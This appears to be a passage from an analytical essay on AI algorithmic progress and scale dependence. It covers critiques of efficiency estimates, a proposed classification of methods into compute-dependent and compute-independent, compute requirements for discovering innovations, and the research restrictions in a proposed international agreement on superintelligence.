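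Forethought cites figures from an earlier version of the same study that show the size of this effect. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold, a doubling time of about 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, a doubling time of about 13 months, and nearly all of it came from replacing the LSTM.

### Objections to the estimates

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) questions the assumption that all developers had equally good methods. The regression used to estimate progress divides the yearly improvement in performance by the improvement from a larger dataset. If the groups with the most data also had the best methods, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates the rate of progress.

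Whitfill's comparison with controlled experiments suggested the opposite. The fitted benefit of data looked too small, and a first estimate suggested that the rate of progress was overstated about ninefold. Taken literally, this would cut the rate from 2.83 times a year to about 1.12, and the total from 22,000 to about 3. That is less than experiments found even at tiny scale, so the ninefold correction is probably too large. Even so, in a review for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate calls the objection potentially devastating.

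The experimental accounting has its own weak point, the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed, changing this gap by 25 percent raises the total gain about tenfold or lowers it about sevenfold. If the coefficients of the power laws stay fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably prefer the narrower range, because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted losses at sizes they measured. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variants, so that conclusion is more reliable than any estimate of the total.

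Epoch AI's review finds the argument for scale dependence plausible but warns that it extrapolates a long way, from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to models at 10^23, and that the degree of scale dependence might change over that range. The review also suggests better training data as a rival explanation. Capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than old methods used at larger scale.

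Distillation complicates the measurement further. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Including such models in an estimate makes compute spent on training the original model look like better software.

More observations of published models would not easily settle the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for later models that either matched earlier ones with less compute or did better with the same compute. It found too few starting models spread over several orders of magnitude to test whether progress depends on scale. Published estimates of this progress, collected by Epoch AI, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The review's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this guess includes training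 after pretraining.

### Sorting methods into two classes

To treat scale-dependent methods differently, a regulator would first have to identify them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods are scale-invariant, while compute-dependent methods give little or no benefit at a baseline level of compute but a large benefit with more.

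They put the transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the dependent class. In sparse attention, the model computes attention from each token to only some of the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, the attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when people use the trained model. The independent class contains layer normalization, rotary position encoding (which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position) and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute ordinary attention on a graphics processor.

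Sanderson and colleagues tested the classification by training small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps. They measured the compute-equivalent gain in training steps.

| Change | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.836 | 1.421 |
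| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| The three independent changes together | independent | 3.483 | 1.800 |

Multi-query and sparse attention did better in the larger model, as the classification predicts. But neither gain exceeded 1, so neither method helped at either size tested. Their large benefit at scale is inferred from the direction of change between these two sizes, which differ by only about a factor of two.

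The losses in the same experiment contradict these gains. At 110 million parameters, the unmodified model's lowest loss was 3.542, compared with 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention. By the paper's definition, a model that reaches a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1. Some of the published numbers are either wrong or calculated differently. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already clearly ahead at 110 million parameters.

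The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods also fell with scale, from 3.5 to 1.8, so the gain from every method in the table either moved towards 1 or ended there. Something common to the larger runs could have caused this. For example, 50,000 steps is far short of the roughly 600,000 that a full-size model of this kind needs to converge, and differences between methods might appear later in training in larger models.

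Other researchers classify the same methods differently. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues call it dependent. Forethought also considers it dependent, citing estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the 20-fold gain Krajewski and colleagues calculated at 10^20 FLOP. The label can also refer to different benefits. Multi-query attention saves almost no training compute, and Sanderson and colleagues classify it as dependent mainly because its memory savings matter more as models grow. A law that used the term would have to specify which benefit counts.

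### Whether limits on compute would block discovery

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy shortages, chip export controls or legal caps, would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, because a scale-dependent idea may look unimpressive until someone tests it in a large run. Sanderson and colleagues agree in part. They expect hardware controls to slow the largest advances, but not to stop developers from finding and combining improvements that work at any size.

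Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations used in pretraining the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
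| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no compute to develop, because they do a mathematically identical calculation faster and could be checked without a full training run. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

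The counts leave out failed experiments, so the true amounts were larger. They also leave out the later, larger tests that a scale-dependent idea needs before anyone trusts it. The transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP to show that the design beat recurrent networks at translation. Showing that it was the best basis for models thousands of times larger took far more compute, but a developer under a cap would have no use for that information.

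Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Some of this growth probably reflects abundant compute, since researchers with less could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

Better tuning could also reveal some advantages at smaller sizes, as it did for neural translation, so a cap might hide an idea's advantage only until someone tuned the small version properly. Tuning would not help with ideas that have no benefit at small scale under any settings.

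Scale-dependent methods most benefit developers who already have the most compute, which further complicates export controls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the largest developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small ones gained little beyond what better chips gave them. Large developers may also find more of the scale-invariant improvements because, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, they can run many more small experiments and automate the search. A rule that restricted only large-scale experiments would leave that advantage in place.

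### Research restrictions in a draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague, 2025) proposes restricting both compute and research. All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) is likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods.

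Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues define restricted research as work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes their proposed agreement harder to verify. The ban would cover some machine-learning research and could extend to other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal. For approved runs between the two compute limits, inspectors would check that developers use only methods from an approved list, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also rely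 on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but give three reasons for it here. Past progress cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, and if that continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. A sudden breakthrough could have the same effect with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also need much less compute from the start.

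Forethought replies that the threefold rate came largely from growing compute. If a cap held compute constant, algorithms would improve more slowly, so the cap would work better than the proposal assumes and a research ban would be less necessary. A ban would work badly if compute kept growing. One proposal, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. At that scale, even a badly built version of a scale-dependent method might beat the old method by so much that researchers would easily notice.

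The first part of this reply is weaker at the proposed limits than at the 10^18 FLOP of Forethought's calculation. The 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct applies to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the proposed monitoring limit, and corresponds to 2.1 times a year. At 3 times a year, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run of 10^24 after about 4.2 years. At 2.1 times, it would take about 6.2 years, so scale dependence would give the agreement about two more years. The agreement could stay effective for much longer if there is no other change as large as the transformer, but the historical record doesn't show how likely that is.

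The compute limits would also do little to prevent discovery. Each of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^24 FLOP across all its published experiments, and 24 of them took less than 10^22. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed could perform 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, and repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in under an hour and a half. This supports Scher and colleagues' view that a compute cap needs to be paired with a restriction on research, though their definition of restricted research is hard to apply.

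### What a reviewer could learn from small experiments

Suppose a reviewer in 2017 had to decide whether the transformer counted as restricted research, and could test it only against an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP. According to the power laws that Gundlach and colleagues later fitted, the transformer would match that LSTM with about a seventh of the compute. None of the individual transformer features they tested reduced the compute needed by even a factor of 2, so the reviewer would have good reason to call the transformer a major advance. But the test could not show whether the factor of 7 would stay constant or grow with scale.

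A further test at 10^17 FLOP would help, because the gain there is about 14. Extending the fitted lines gives a gain of about 340 at 10^22 FLOP and 1,200 at 10^24. If a different LSTM exponent made the gap between the two designs' exponents a quarter smaller or larger, the gain at 10^24 would be about 340 or 4,400. The reviewer could reasonably conclude that the advantage was growing, but not by how much.

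This is a favourable case, because the comparison used transformers that had been tuned for years. If the version under review had needed three times as much compute as a well-tuned one, its gain at 10^16 FLOP would have been about 2.4, not far above the 1.87 from moving the normalization layers. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the LSTM did better than the transformer at small sizes, so a reviewer using their data might have judged the transformer harmless.

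A rule based on the slope would also need a cut-off. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 0.004 difference between the exponents of their early and modern transformers as negligible. If the difference is real, the modern design's advantage would still slightly more than double between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP. A low cut-off would classify a collection of ordinary refinements as scale-dependent, while a high one might miss a method whose slope a small test had understated.

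With an approved list, inspectors don't have to predict a method's value at scale, because they only need to recognise the method. But the list excludes harmless new methods, such as changes that mainly make training more stable, along with dangerous ones. To add a method to the list, someone would still have to judge its effect at scale, and the most informative test would be a large training run of the kind the agreement restricts.
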